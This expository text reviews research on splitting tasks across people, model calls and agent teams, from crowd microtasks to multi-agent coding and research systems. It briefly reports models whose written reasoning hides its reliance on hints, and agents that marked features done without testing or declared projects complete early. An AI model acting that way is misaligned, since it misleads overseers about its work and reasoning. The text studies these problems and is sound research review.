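Relay players had to work out how to divide a problem while solving it. In most online crowd work, a planner divides the work in advance and gives each worker a "microtask". Cheng, Teevan and colleagues (2015) tested microtasks in *Break It Down*, using three kinds of job that were easy to divide. Each of the 110 participants did one kind of job, both whole and in pieces.

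The first task was to add up the ten prices on a receipt. In the divided version, participants saw one price at a time and added it to a running total. The second was to sort seven lines of numbers by how many odd numbers each contained, either all at once or by comparing two lines at a time. The third was to transcribe a 30-second recording, either whole or in five parts that ended at natural pauses.

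People took about 42 seconds longer to add up the receipt in pieces, and they also sorted more slowly. Transcription was not significantly slower, perhaps because people who had the whole recording kept stopping it anyway. Participants made fewer mistakes with the divided versions of all three tasks, and 77% preferred them. The researchers suggested that the extra steps let people write down some of what they would otherwise have to work out in their heads. For example, someone who types a running total after every price does not have to remember it.

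Dividing the jobs may also have made interruptions less disruptive. In half the trials, an unrelated sum appeared on the screen eight times, about ten seconds apart. These interruptions seemed to slow people down when they worked on a whole job but not when they worked in pieces, though the overall difference fell short of statistical significance. Simon's watchmaker had the same advantage, because he could put down a finished unit without losing it.

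These results are more encouraging than the relay's, but the test was much easier. The same person did all the pieces within half an hour, so nobody had to take over from a stranger or work without knowing what the job was. The researchers had also worked out a sensible way to divide the task beforehand, and they noted that many complex tasks have no obvious structure of this kind. The pieces were narrow too, whereas Ought's relay players had broad tasks and very little time to take in the context.

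A planned division can help with larger jobs too. Researchers hired 22 freelancers online and formed six teams to build the same small web app, a task list for planning parties. Three teams followed a workflow that set out the design stages, who was responsible for each and what they had to hand over. The other three had the same tools but organised themselves. Teams with the workflow needed 13 hours of work on average, and the others nearly 24, partly because people invented work for themselves while they waited for colleagues. But three teams per group is a very small sample, and the slowest team with a workflow beat the fastest without one by only 17 minutes. The pieces also took hours and went to specialists, who could use a group chat and a shared folder throughout, and nobody withheld the full picture from them.

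App designers already know roughly which steps they will need. Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein (2018) argued in *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* that crowdsourcing workflows constrain complex work. Bernstein, a Stanford computer scientist, gave a reason in Stanford News' *Stanford researchers develop crowdsourcing software to convene rapid, on-demand 'flash organizations'*. He said the most important goals are open-ended, so nobody can define all the work in advance or split it into thousands of independent parts, and people have to adapt and replan as they go. He was not neutral, because he was presenting his group's own alternative, a temporary online organisation whose members can reorganise it during a project. Still, the relay players had the same trouble on a small scale. They could do a ten-minute task once someone had identified it, but they often did not know what the next task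 was.

### How much of this applies to AI instances

Crowd work has already influenced how people use language models. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023) reviews 107 papers and describes designs that suit both crowds and chains of model calls. For example, several people or AI instances can do the same task independently to produce varied ideas.

Some of the relay's problems should be much smaller with AI. A model can read ten pages of notes in seconds, so an instance with ten minutes has most of that time left for the problem. Copies of one model also have the same skills, unlike volunteers, who differ widely in their ability to solve Project Euler puzzles. Developers can give every instance the same rules about tests and notes. They can also train models to hand work over well, for example by rewarding an instance when its successor finishes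 the task. The people in the relay had to discover over several turns that helping the next player mattered more than getting as far as possible in their own turn.

The 41-player chain is a more doubtful case. An AI instance could read the faulty program and the puzzle in a fraction of its session, and might well find the bug. But if one copy misses the bug, the next 40 may miss it too, for the same reasons that voting among copies is unreliable. Faster reading also doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice the project needs a primality test, which has to happen before an instance can write one.

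An instance of a current model could easily read a whole film review of 5,000 characters, and would then probably avoid the mistake about the activists. But Ought used short reviews and tight limits to stand in for sources that no judge could read in full, and it eventually hoped to evaluate claims about whole collections of books. The same problem arises when a project's record is too long for one instance to use well, or when developers withhold most of it so that the instance cannot tell what its work is for. An instance that sees only three suspicious lines from a month of another model's transcripts is in much the same position as the judge who saw only two quotations about brats.

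Developers could let the instance search the transcripts itself, as Ought's pointers let a worker open parts of a novel. This works if the instance knows what to look for, but a judge who has taken "kids" to mean teenagers has no reason to search the review for mention of a college degree.

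## Do language models reason better when a question is split into isolated parts?

Language models make the same kind of mistake as Ought's judges when they read a text in pieces. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021) describes a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to summarise whole novels. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand. The model saw only that passage and summarised it as a marriage proposal, but the rest of the chapter makes clear that the request is for a dance.

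### Summaries of summaries

GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, while the training books averaged more than 100,000 words. A program therefore cut each book into short sections, and the model summarised each section in roughly a fifth to a tenth of its length. The program then joined neighbouring summaries, usually ten or more at a time, and the model summarised the combined text. This continued until one summary covered the whole book. The program also gave the model as many summaries of earlier parts as would fit, so the sections were not completely isolated.

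People trained the model by writing example summaries and by choosing the better of two that it had written. They compared each summary only with the text the model had received, so nobody had to read a whole book to give feedback. Reading whole books would have made each piece of training data more than 50 times as expensive. But someone who compared the marriage summary with the passage alone would have had little reason to reject it.

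The final test used 40 popular books from 2020 that the model had never seen. Two people read each book, wrote a summary, and rated the model's summaries and each other's on a scale from 1 to 7. The best model got a 6 for just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for just over 15%, but on average its summaries were much worse than the human ones. Summaries of whole books got lower ratings than the summaries at any single stage, because mistakes accumulated from one stage to the next.

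Many of the summaries read like lists of events. One version's best summary of Barack Obama's memoir says he "introduces Laura", who has breast cancer, then moves on to Middle East policy without explaining who she is. The summaries also left out important details, because the model had to keep or drop each one without the later text that might show why it mattered. A clue in a mystery may look trivial until the last chapter, and resentment between two characters may build through remarks that are each too minor for a chapter summary.

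When a text is too long for a model's context, developers can let the model choose what to read instead of cutting the text up in advance. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a method that keeps the text outside the context and lets the model write code to search it, divide it and call the model again on selected parts. With GPT-5, this method scored a median of 26% higher across the paper's benchmarks than compaction, in which a model summarises its context as it goes, at a comparable cost. The model can return to the original text for a detail it skipped, but it needs some reason to look.

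### Subquestions in fresh contexts

Splitting a question can also make it easier to see how a model reached its answer. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, compared three ways of getting an Anthropic model to reason in writing:

- In chain of thought, the model reasons step by step in one context and then answers.
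- In chain-of-thought decomposition, it writes subquestions and answers them one after another, also in one context.
- In factored decomposition, it writes a list of subquestions, and a fresh context answers each one without the original question. The model can then revise the list using those answers. When it has enough information, it gets the original question again, together with all the subquestions and answers, and gives a final answer.

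For example, one question was whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. In factored decomposition, the model answers "When was the band The Shins formed?" in one context and the same question about Paramore in another. It can answer each without seeing the comparison.

Reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model arrived at its answer. Nobody could observe that directly, so the researchers tested whether the answer depended on the written reasoning. They cut the reasoning short to see how soon the model settled on its final answer. They also inserted a mistake into one step, let the model continue from there, and counted how often the answer changed. In another test, the user suggested a wrong answer. If accuracy fell and the reasoning never mentioned the suggestion, the reasoning had left out something that influenced the answer.

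The table gives averages over 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four collections. A higher truncation score means the model needed more of its reasoning to reach the same answer.

| Method | Accuracy | Truncation score | Answers changed by a mistake | Accuracy change after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 10.8 | 9.6% | −21.3 points |
| Chain-of-thought decomposition | 85.6% | 11.7 | 28.7% | −29.1 points |
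| Factored decomposition | 81.8% | 20.5 | 33.6% | −9.2 points |

Factored decomposition was the most faithful by all three measures, but it was 4.2 points less accurate than chain of thought. The model scored 79.7% when it was given worked examples but wrote no reasoning, so factored decomposition kept only about a third of the accuracy gained from written reasoning. Some of the loss may have come from badly written subquestions. The model sometimes wrote a subquestion that made no sense without the original question, got no useful answer, and then repeated it instead of fixing it.

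Isolation helped when the prompt was misleading. After a wrong suggestion, accuracy was about 73% for factored decomposition and about 65% for chain of thought, calculated by subtracting the drops in the table. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) offers a way to understand this. In faithful reasoning, the prompt influences the answer only through the written steps, whereas in unfaithful reasoning it can also influence the answer directly. A user's guess about the comparison cannot affect an answer written in a context that contains only the question about The Shins. The guess is still present in the contexts where the model writes the subquestions and gives the final answer, which may explain the remaining nine-point drop.

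In the mistake test, an inserted mistake changed the answer three and a half times as often with factored decomposition as with chain of thought. A model that relies on its written steps will also rely on the wrong ones, so researchers who separate the steps to make them easier to inspect have more reason to check them for errors.

These figures come from one 2023 model, built on the same base as Claude 1.3, and current models reason differently. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a test, limited to suggested answers, in which three models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than models without that training. But Chen and colleagues, cited in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), found that such models disclosed their reliance on a hint less than 20% of the time. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (November 2026) still lists answering subproblems separately among the ways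 to improve faithfulness. The reason for isolating subquestions still applies, but the four-point loss in accuracy may be larger or smaller today.

### One long run or several short ones

Comparisons between one long run and several short ones can be misleading if the short runs use more computation in total. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares one agent with several, giving both setups the same total number of thinking tokens. On questions that require combining several facts, the single agent consistently did as well as the group or better.

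They explain this with the data processing inequality, a result from information theory. If a worker reads a source X and writes a report Y, and someone else uses only the report to reach an answer Z, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The answer cannot contain more information about the source than the report did. An agent that has the source and uses it perfectly therefore gains nothing from someone else's report. Real models do not use their context perfectly, especially when it is long or full of irrelevant material. Tran and Kiela accordingly expect division to become competitive when a single agent uses its context badly, or when the group can spend more computation.

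Several short runs may cost less than one long run on some hard problems. *From Atomic to Agentic* (2026) describes competition mathematics problems on which Gemini 3 Pro often needed a limit of more than 20,000 tokens and sometimes still ran out. Many could be completed in two to four steps of about 4,000 tokens each, or 8,000 to 16,000 in total. The researchers call this a preliminary observation and do not claim that dividing a problem generally saves money.

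Developers can also keep contexts short without dividing the question. In *The Markovian Thinker* (2025), a model reasons in chunks of, for example, 8,000 tokens. After each chunk, it starts a fresh context with the prompt and a short passage from the end of that chunk. Training teaches the model to put what it will need into that passage. The computation for attention (the comparison of each token with the earlier ones) grows with the square of the length in an ordinary run, but in proportion to the length with fixed-size chunks. A 96,000-token run in 8,000-token chunks therefore needs about a twelfth as much of this computation as an ordinary run, ignoring the carried-over text. Ought's relay was similar, except that its players had never trained together.

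### A million moves without a mistake

Very small pieces work best when the method is already known. Without dividing the task, leading models could solve the Towers of Hanoi with five or six disks, which takes at most 63 moves, but their success rate collapsed with more disks. MAKER, a system by Meyerson and colleagues that divides the task and uses voting, completed the million moves of the 20-disk version with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini.

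The strategy in each call had two rules: move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise make the only legal move that leaves it in place. The call had to return the move and the new position of all the disks. The system limited answers to 750 tokens because long answers were often confused. The error rate was around one in a thousand for short answers, but about one in ten beyond roughly 700 tokens.

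An answer needed a lead of three votes to win, so three identical answers in a row were enough, but after a vote of three to one the system had to ask again. The system then passed the winning position to the next call.

The required lead depends on the number of steps. The vote has to go right at every one of s steps, so the formula for a single vote, raised to the power s, gives the chance of finishing without an error:

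P = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

As before, p is the chance that one answer is right, and k is the required lead. For p = 0.99 and 20 disks, a lead of three gives only a 34% chance of completing the puzzle, but a lead of four gives 99%. GPT-4.1 mini made fewer errors than a p of 0.99 implies, so a lead of three was enough. The lead needed for a given chance of success grows with the logarithm of s. With 30 disks the puzzle takes more than a billion moves, but the lead needed for a 95% chance of success rises only to six, from four with 20 disks.

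Each step takes about k/(2p − 1) votes on average, so the total number of votes grows in proportion to s × ln s. The extra votes can run in parallel, but the steps still have to happen in order.

Larger pieces make voting much more expensive, because two answers count as the same only if every move matches. If each move is right with probability p, a call that makes m moves gets them all right with probability pᵐ, and as that probability falls, the number of calls needed rises steeply. By Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula, again with p = 0.99, a task costs about twice as much with 100 moves per call as with one, and more than 10,000 times as much with 1,000. The formula assumes that a call's cost is proportional to its number of moves. It leaves out the cost of reading the same instructions on every call, which would count against one-move calls.

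The Towers of Hanoi suits this method unusually well because it has a known strategy, each handoff needs only a line of text, and the steps are about equally easy. One step still took 18 votes. In the wrong answers to that step, the model had read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end, so it mistook disk 14 for the top disk and put disk 13 on it. The researchers acknowledge that a short program could solve the puzzle without a language model. They used the puzzle to test whether a model can follow instructions a million times without an error.

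### When a few steps are hard

A known method isn't enough if the model consistently gets one of its steps wrong. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested one-move calls on both the Towers of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping. In Checkers Jumping, two blocks of n coloured pieces swap places along a row by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. The models again received the complete strategy. With OpenAI's o4-mini, one-move calls failed beyond n = 11, even with voting. The n = 11 puzzle takes 143 moves, a tiny fraction of the number MAKER completed.

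Most moves caused almost no errors, but on a few the model was wrong more than half the time. Voting makes errors on those moves more likely. If the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise, the right answer wins only 23% of the time when the vote requires a lead of three, and less than 2% of the time when it requires a lead of ten. When the wrong answer wins, the next call gets the wrong position with no record of how it came about, so it cannot go back and correct the mistake.

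Pushkin and Abbé addressed this by giving the model a little more context. Their system first asks for the next move several times and accepts it if all the answers agree. If they differ, the model writes out eight moves in a row, starting from the current position and from the one before it, and the system chooses the next move by a vote among these sequences. Looking ahead can show the model that a move leads to a contradiction. With this method o4-mini solved the puzzle up to n = 13, or 195 moves. Writing eight moves slightly reduced its accuracy on easy steps but improved it on the hardest ones. The system still can't catch an error when every answer gives the same wrong move, because it never looks ahead in that case.

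The hard steps differed largely from model to model, which suggests that a mixed group could do better than copies of one model. This may not hold for other tasks. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) tested 14 systems that answer without long deliberation. In 141 situations, all 14 had the facts right but chose the wrong action. GPT-6.1, which had more time to deliberate, chose correctly in only 40% of those situations.

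*Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how much shared errors reduce the value of extra votes. If the correlation between any two voters is γ, then n voters are worth about as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, a hundred voters are worth about 4.8 independent ones, and no number of voters is worth more than five. The formula describes how much the vote share varies by chance. Enough votes will still find the right answer if each voter is always more likely to be right than wrong, but on the hardest Checkers Jumping moves o4-mini was more likely to be wrong.

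### Finding the steps

In both puzzles, the researchers gave the model its strategy. In principle, a suitable division exists for any problem a computer can solve. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) proved in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* that a model that can call itself in fresh contexts can carry out a computation of T steps if each context has room for the input plus a number of tokens proportional to log T. In one of their proofs, the model simulates an ordinary computer program. For example, to find what is stored at one place in memory at step 1,000, it calls itself to find what was stored at a few places at step 999, and so on back to the start.

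This is a mathematical version of Ought's point that a tree of workspaces can carry out any algorithm, and it also requires that someone already have the algorithm. The calls may also repeat the same work an enormous number of times, and every call needs room for its input. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, models learned known search procedures, one for logic puzzles and one for a 4×4 version of Go, from worked examples produced by other programs.

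Meyerson and colleagues also had the model find its own steps. Some calls proposed how to split a multiplication into two simpler tasks and how to combine the results, and other calls voted on the proposals. With enough votes, the system did better than a single call, getting every product right for five-digit numbers and 95% for six-digit numbers. But long multiplication is a textbook procedure, so the model had to recall and apply a method rather than invent one.

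Competition mathematics is a better test, because its problems don't come with a list of steps. In *Training LLMs for Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning Elevates Test-Time Scalability*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked various models to write subproblems, solve them in order and then solve the original problem. Most did worse than with ordinary chain of thought. On four sets of competition problems, the average score of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters fell from 5.6% to 0.4%. The score of a newer Qwen model with 4 billion parameters fell only from 42.7% to 40.2%.

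The researchers trained the newer model by rewarding correct final answers and subproblems that led to at least one correct solution. This raised its score with subproblems to 46.1%, compared with 37.5% for a copy trained on chain of thought. That gap overstates the benefit, because chain-of-thought training had made the copy worse than it was at the start. After further training on hard problems, the lead shrank to 51.3% against 49.9%. The researchers also had to require at least three subproblems, because otherwise the model learned to stop writing useful ones and went back to solving the whole problem directly.

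The model also had access to the original problem and all its earlier work while it solved the subproblems, so the experiment tested splitting a problem without isolating the parts. The model could learn which ways of splitting problems worked only because every training problem had a known answer.

Meyerson and colleagues distinguish executing a plan from the insight needed to come up with one, and claim success only for execution. Some alignment research consists mostly of execution. Suppose a team has settled on a definition of lying and wants to apply it to 100,000 transcripts. It could give each transcript to several fresh instances, let them vote, and estimate the cost from the error rate on a sample that people have labelled. It should also check whether the errors cluster on particular kinds of transcript, as they did on particular moves in Checkers Jumping. Success would not be evidence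 that the same instances could have defined lying themselves.

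## When does a team of agents with separate contexts beat one agent?

In the Towers of Hanoi, each call had everything it needed in a few lines of text. An agent that searches for evidence or runs an experiment has to use tools, react to the results and revise its plan. What it learns stays in its own context unless it passes it on. Several such agents can do much better or much worse than one, depending mostly on the task.

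### One agent and four kinds of team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared five ways of organising AI agents:

- A single agent does all the work in one context.
- In an independent team, the agents never communicate, and a program joins their answers together without comparing them.
- In a centralised team, an orchestrator hands out subtasks and checks the results over several rounds.
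- In a decentralised team, all the agents exchange messages in rounds of debate until they reach a consensus.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its agents can also send each other a limited number of messages.

The version revised in April 2026 covers 260 combinations of design, model and benchmark. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the most capable were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every design used the same prompts, tools and maximum total number of reasoning steps, so each agent in a team got fewer steps than an agent working alone.

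The table shows the single agent's average score on each benchmark and how much higher or lower two of the teams scored, as a percentage of that score. For example, if the single agent scored 30%, +50% would mean the team scored 45%.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
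| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on the web | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported software problems | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Workbench | Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| PlanCraft | Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

All four teams did far better than the single agent on financial analysis, but 39% to 70% worse on PlanCraft. The decentralised team did 9.2% better than the single agent on BrowseComp-Plus and 5.6% better on Workbench. Averaged over all teams and benchmarks, the teams did 0.3% worse than the single agent.

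The transcripts show why the finance and Minecraft results differed so much. In PlanCraft, a single agent took three turns to look up the recipe for a stone wall, put six blocks on the crafting grid and make the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third to do the crafting. Only the third agent's work was necessary. In the financial tasks, one agent could study regulation and news while others studied company filings or operations, and none had to wait for another. A single agent searched for one thing after another and did not look widely enough.

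Difficulty does not explain the contrast. Kim and colleagues gave Finance Agent and PlanCraft almost the same complexity scores (0.41 and 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1). Unlike the Minecraft plans, the financial questions had parts that barely affect one another, as in Simon's building.

The teams and the single agent may not have had equal budgets. Kim and colleagues say that every design used an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial. But they also report that the single agent achieved three times as many successes per token as the centralised team, even though the two had almost the same average success rate (46.6% and 46.3%). That is impossible if both used the same number of tokens. They also say that teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times the single agent's token budget, which matches the increase in the number of turns. If the teams did get more computation, their losses on PlanCraft are more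 striking, but some of their gain in finance may have come from the extra computation rather than from dividing the work.

### What the numbers can predict

Independent teams amplified errors an estimated 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised teams. These estimates are based on the tokens in the transcripts and measure how much extra work came from failures of coordination, not how many more answers were wrong. The difference in failed tasks was small, with independent teams failing 63% of the time on average and single agents 53%. The error figures also did not significantly predict performance once the analysis controlled for other features of the teams.

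The independent team was a weak competitor because nobody compared its agents' answers or took a vote. An orchestrator that checked the work did seem to reduce certain kinds of mistakes. For instance, agents left out information they needed at a rate of 24.1% in independent teams and 8.3% in centralised ones.

Kim and colleagues used their results to build a formula for predicting how well a given design will do. On data held back from the fitting, the formula explained 37% of the variation in scores. A much simpler formula, which used only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explained 36%, so the detailed measurements of messages, overhead and errors added about one percentage point. With a different measure of model ability, the full formula explained about 41%.

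The full formula was better at choosing between designs. It picked the best one for 87% of the held-out configurations, but those came from the same six benchmarks. Its score predictions were much less accurate on a benchmark outside that set, and alignment research would also be outside it.

The researchers consider their most reliable finding to be that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This rule fitted 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. But their strictest statistical test supported only the claim that all designs do better on tasks where a single agent does well, not the claim that teams help less on those tasks. If the rule holds, teams help less now than they did in this experiment, because single agents have improved a great deal since the models it tested came out.

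Larger teams also spend more of their time coordinating. Kim and colleagues found that the total number of turns T grew with the number of agents n roughly as

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)¹·⁷²⁴

By this formula, a team of ten needs about three times as many turns as a team of five, whereas Brooks's count of possible pairs would rise by a factor of 4.5. The formula is based on teams much smaller than ten, but a separate test with up to nine agents also found a limit to useful team size. Teams using Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, and decentralised teams using the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar pattern in app development, where each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight, while total token use kept rising as teams grew.

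These limits matter less for the proposal to divide research among hundreds of instances if those instances don't need to talk to one another. The instances would still need instructions, and someone would still have to read what they produce.

### A brief out and a report back

*SearchSwarm* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a web research system that works this way. A main agent with a 128,000-token context plans the research and sends subtasks to subagents, which are copies of the same model with 64,000-token contexts. The subagents can work in parallel and have the same search tools as the main agent, but they cannot delegate further.

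A subagent gets a brief but none of the main agent's earlier work, and it returns only a report, so the main agent doesn't see the searches behind it. Every important claim in the report has to cite a source, which the main agent can open to check the claim. This partly addresses Tran and Kiela's point about information lost in reports. The main agent often did follow citations back to the page. When it used the web itself, it mostly opened pages to check claims and left the searching to subagents.

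Each brief describes the subtask and explains why it matters to the larger question, what the main agent has already established, what is still uncertain and which leads have failed. Lan and colleagues found that subagents given only bare instructions tended to search aimlessly or investigate facts that the main agent had already confirmed. Developers who want to hide a project's purpose from an untrusted model would have to leave out the context that made these subagents useful.

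In one example, the system had to identify an Australian motorway from seven clues, including its funding, builders and former name. The main agent gave three subagents different groups of clues, and all three identified the road as the Coomera Connector in Queensland. One clue about the builders still didn't quite fit, so the main agent sent two more subagents to check the contractor and the funding before it answered. The subagents could work separately because each clue was a separate fact about the same road. Only the main agent could notice the inconsistency, because it had all the reports.

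Lan and colleagues tested delegation on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online but easy to check. On 200 of these questions, the large model DeepSeek V3.2 scored 47.7% without delegation. It scored 50.0% with subagents but no guidance on using them, and 57.7% with full instructions on when to delegate, how to write briefs and how to cite sources. The first gain is about five questions and could easily be chance. It is unclear how much of the second gain came from better briefs, because the model also delegated more often.

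The researchers then trained a smaller model on transcripts of successful delegation. On a Chinese version of BrowseComp, it scored 73.3% with subagents and 53.3% without them. This comparison favors subagents, because without them the model had to fit everything into one context and answer as soon as it was full. MiroThinker-1.7-mini, a model of the same size that manages its context in other ways, scored 72.3%. On the full English set, the model with subagents scored 68.1% and MiroThinker scored 67.9%. This comparison isn't exact either, because the models were trained differently, but it suggests that much of the 20-point gain came from not running out of context rather than from dividing the work. Lan and colleagues describe their system as one agent managing its context rather than a team.

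### Reading in parallel and writing alone

In June 2025, two companies that build agents published seemingly opposite advice one day apart. Walden Yan of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, told developers not to build multi-agent systems, while Anthropic explained how it had built one.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that plans a search, usually starts three to five subagents in parallel, reads their findings and decides whether to start more. In an internal test, a Claude Opus 4 lead agent with smaller Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. One task was to list the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The team succeeded by dividing up the companies, while the single agent searched for the answers one after another and failed.

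The team also used far more computation. According to Anthropic, an agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about fifteen times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as one agent. Anthropic attributes most of the benefit to this extra token use. On BrowseComp, token count alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Separate contexts are useful partly because they let a system use more tokens on a question than would fit into one context.

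Vague briefs wasted some of those tokens. In early versions, the lead agent might tell its subagents only to research the semiconductor shortage. One investigated the 2021 crisis in the car industry, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic found that each subagent needed an objective, a format for its answer, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task.

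In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) illustrated a concern about reliability by imagining two subagents building a copy of Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between green pipes. One misunderstands its task and makes a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., while the other makes a bird that moves nothing like the original. Showing both subagents the user's request would prevent some misunderstandings, but the bird and the background might still have different visual styles because neither subagent can see the other's work. Yan concluded that agents should share their full histories, since every action involves unstated decisions, which produce bad results when they conflict.

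He recommended a single agent with one continuous context. For very long tasks, another model could compress the history into its key events and decisions, though he warned that this was hard to get right. Parnas's method of settling shared decisions in advance would not help here, because nobody thinks about the visual style until two subagents have chosen different styles.

The two companies disagreed less than their titles suggest. Anthropic warned that teams were a poor fit for tasks with many dependencies, including most coding, and Yan accepted subagents that answer a well-defined question without writing any code. Anthropic's subagents mostly read, so if two of them read the same page, the system wastes some tokens but neither spoils the other's work. But two agents writing parts of the same program can each do a good job and still produce parts that don't fit together. Kim and colleagues'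 results fit this explanation, since all four kinds of team did worse than a single agent on the software problems.

The same distinction applies within an alignment project. A hundred instances can independently search a hundred batches of transcripts for possible lies. But if ten instances each write part of a new test for lying, one may count a misleading half-truth as a lie while another doesn't, and their scores wouldn't be comparable.

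### When a reviewer should know less

Ten months later, Yan (2026) partly revised his advice in *Multi-Agents*. Cognition now used several agents on one task, but usually let only one of them write code while the others gave advice and criticism.

One of these helpers reviews Devin's code. It finds an average of two bugs in each proposed change, and about 58% of them are severe. Counterintuitively, it works best when it shares no context with the agent that wrote the code. Yan gives two main reasons. First, models make worse decisions as their contexts grow, and the coding agent has a long context after hours of work, while the reviewer starts fresh. Second, the reviewer has to work backwards from the code, so it can question an instruction that the coding agent simply followed. These are a company's claims about its own product, and Yan gives no figures for reviewers that do share context.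 He also plays down the risk that two copies of a model will miss the same bug, but the bugs the reviewer finds don't show how many both copies miss.

Cognition also let a cheaper model consult a stronger one when a task became difficult. If the cheaper model selected what to show, it might leave out facts the stronger one needed, so Cognition found it more practical to share a copy of the entire context. An adviser has to know what the other agent has seen and tried, whereas a reviewer can find many bugs just by reading the code. In research, a fresh instance could check whether a scoring program does what its description claims, but it could hardly recommend the next experiment without knowing how the earlier ones went.

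Devin can also act as a manager that divides a week's work among other copies of itself. At first, managers gave overly detailed orders about code they didn't know well, and agents behaved as if other copies could see information that only they had in context. Yan lists three communication problems as still open, including how an agent can report a discovery that should change what the others are doing. This is a nuisance in software and could be worse in research, where such a discovery may be the most valuable result of the day.

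### How a trusted reference divides a bug hunt

Some teams of agents have written large programs in parallel. Yan mentions a web browser with about 200,000 lines of code and Anthropic's C compiler with about 100,000. (A compiler translates a program into instructions that a processor can run.) He points out that, unlike most software, these projects had a simple criterion of success that a computer can check. For example, a computer can test whether a compiler translates a program correctly.

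A clear test is not always enough to divide the work. Suppose ten agents are building a compiler and have a thousand small test programs. Each agent can take a different failing program and look for the cause. But once the small programs pass, the next test might be to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The kernel is one enormous program that either works or fails as a whole, so all ten agents see the same failure and write different fixes for the same bug. By Amdahl's law, adding agents to entirely serial work gains nothing, and here it makes things worse because the agents overwrite each other's changes.

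A trusted older compiler, such as GCC, makes the task divisible again. Say the kernel has 1,000 source files. Each agent compiles a different 100 with the new compiler and the other 900 with GCC. If the resulting kernel fails, the problem lies in that agent's 100 files. The agent can then move half of them to GCC and try again. If a single file causes the failure, repeated halving finds it in about seven more builds. Ten agents can do this at the same time, each working on its own failure.

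Even with this method, two agents can end up fixing the same bug, because one bug in the compiler may affect files in several batches. Some failures may also occur only when the new compiler handles two particular files together. Each file then passes when tested without the other, so the agents have to test combinations of files.

Alignment researchers sometimes have a trusted reference too. In the earlier example of a model that lies more often after training meant to make it honest, the team still has the old model, the old prompts and the old scoring code. There are eight ways to combine the old and new versions of these three. The team has already run two of them, all old and all new, so six instances can run the rest at once. The results would show which change matters and whether two of them interact. With ten changes there would be 1,024 combinations, and the team would have to choose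 which to test. But a researcher who asks whether a training method will still work on a much more capable system has no trusted version of that system to compare with.

### Notes in place of one long memory

A project that lasts for days won't fit in one context, even if only one agent works on it at a time. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares this to a software project where engineers work in shifts and each arrives with no memory of the previous shift. Ought's relay players were in the same position. Anthropic's solution was to have each session leave files for the next.

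In the first session of Anthropic's method, an agent prepares the project. It writes a setup script for the software, starts a progress log and makes the first entry in the code's version history, according to Public Notes' *TL;DR*, a summary of the method. Anthropic says this agent also turns the product description into a list of tasks. Agents in later sessions build one feature at a time and leave their files for the next session.

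These files address specific failures. *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, another summary of Anthropic's post, reports that agents tried to do too much at once and ran out of context with the code half-finished and undocumented. Later instances saw how much already existed and declared the project complete. Agents also marked features as done without testing them from start to finish. Working on one feature at a time makes a session less likely to end in the middle of something large. A task list shows a new instance what remains, and a version history lets it return to code that worked. These measures don't force an agent to test a feature before marking it as done. In later work, Anthropic gave evaluation to a separate agent.

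In November 2025, Anthropic still described steady progress across many contexts as an open problem. Some of the difficulty depends on the model. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it approached its context limit, so Anthropic restarted it with a fresh context. Anthropic warns that such workarounds can become outdated as models improve. If a developer divides a project into short sessions because of one model's weakness, the next model may do better with a long session.

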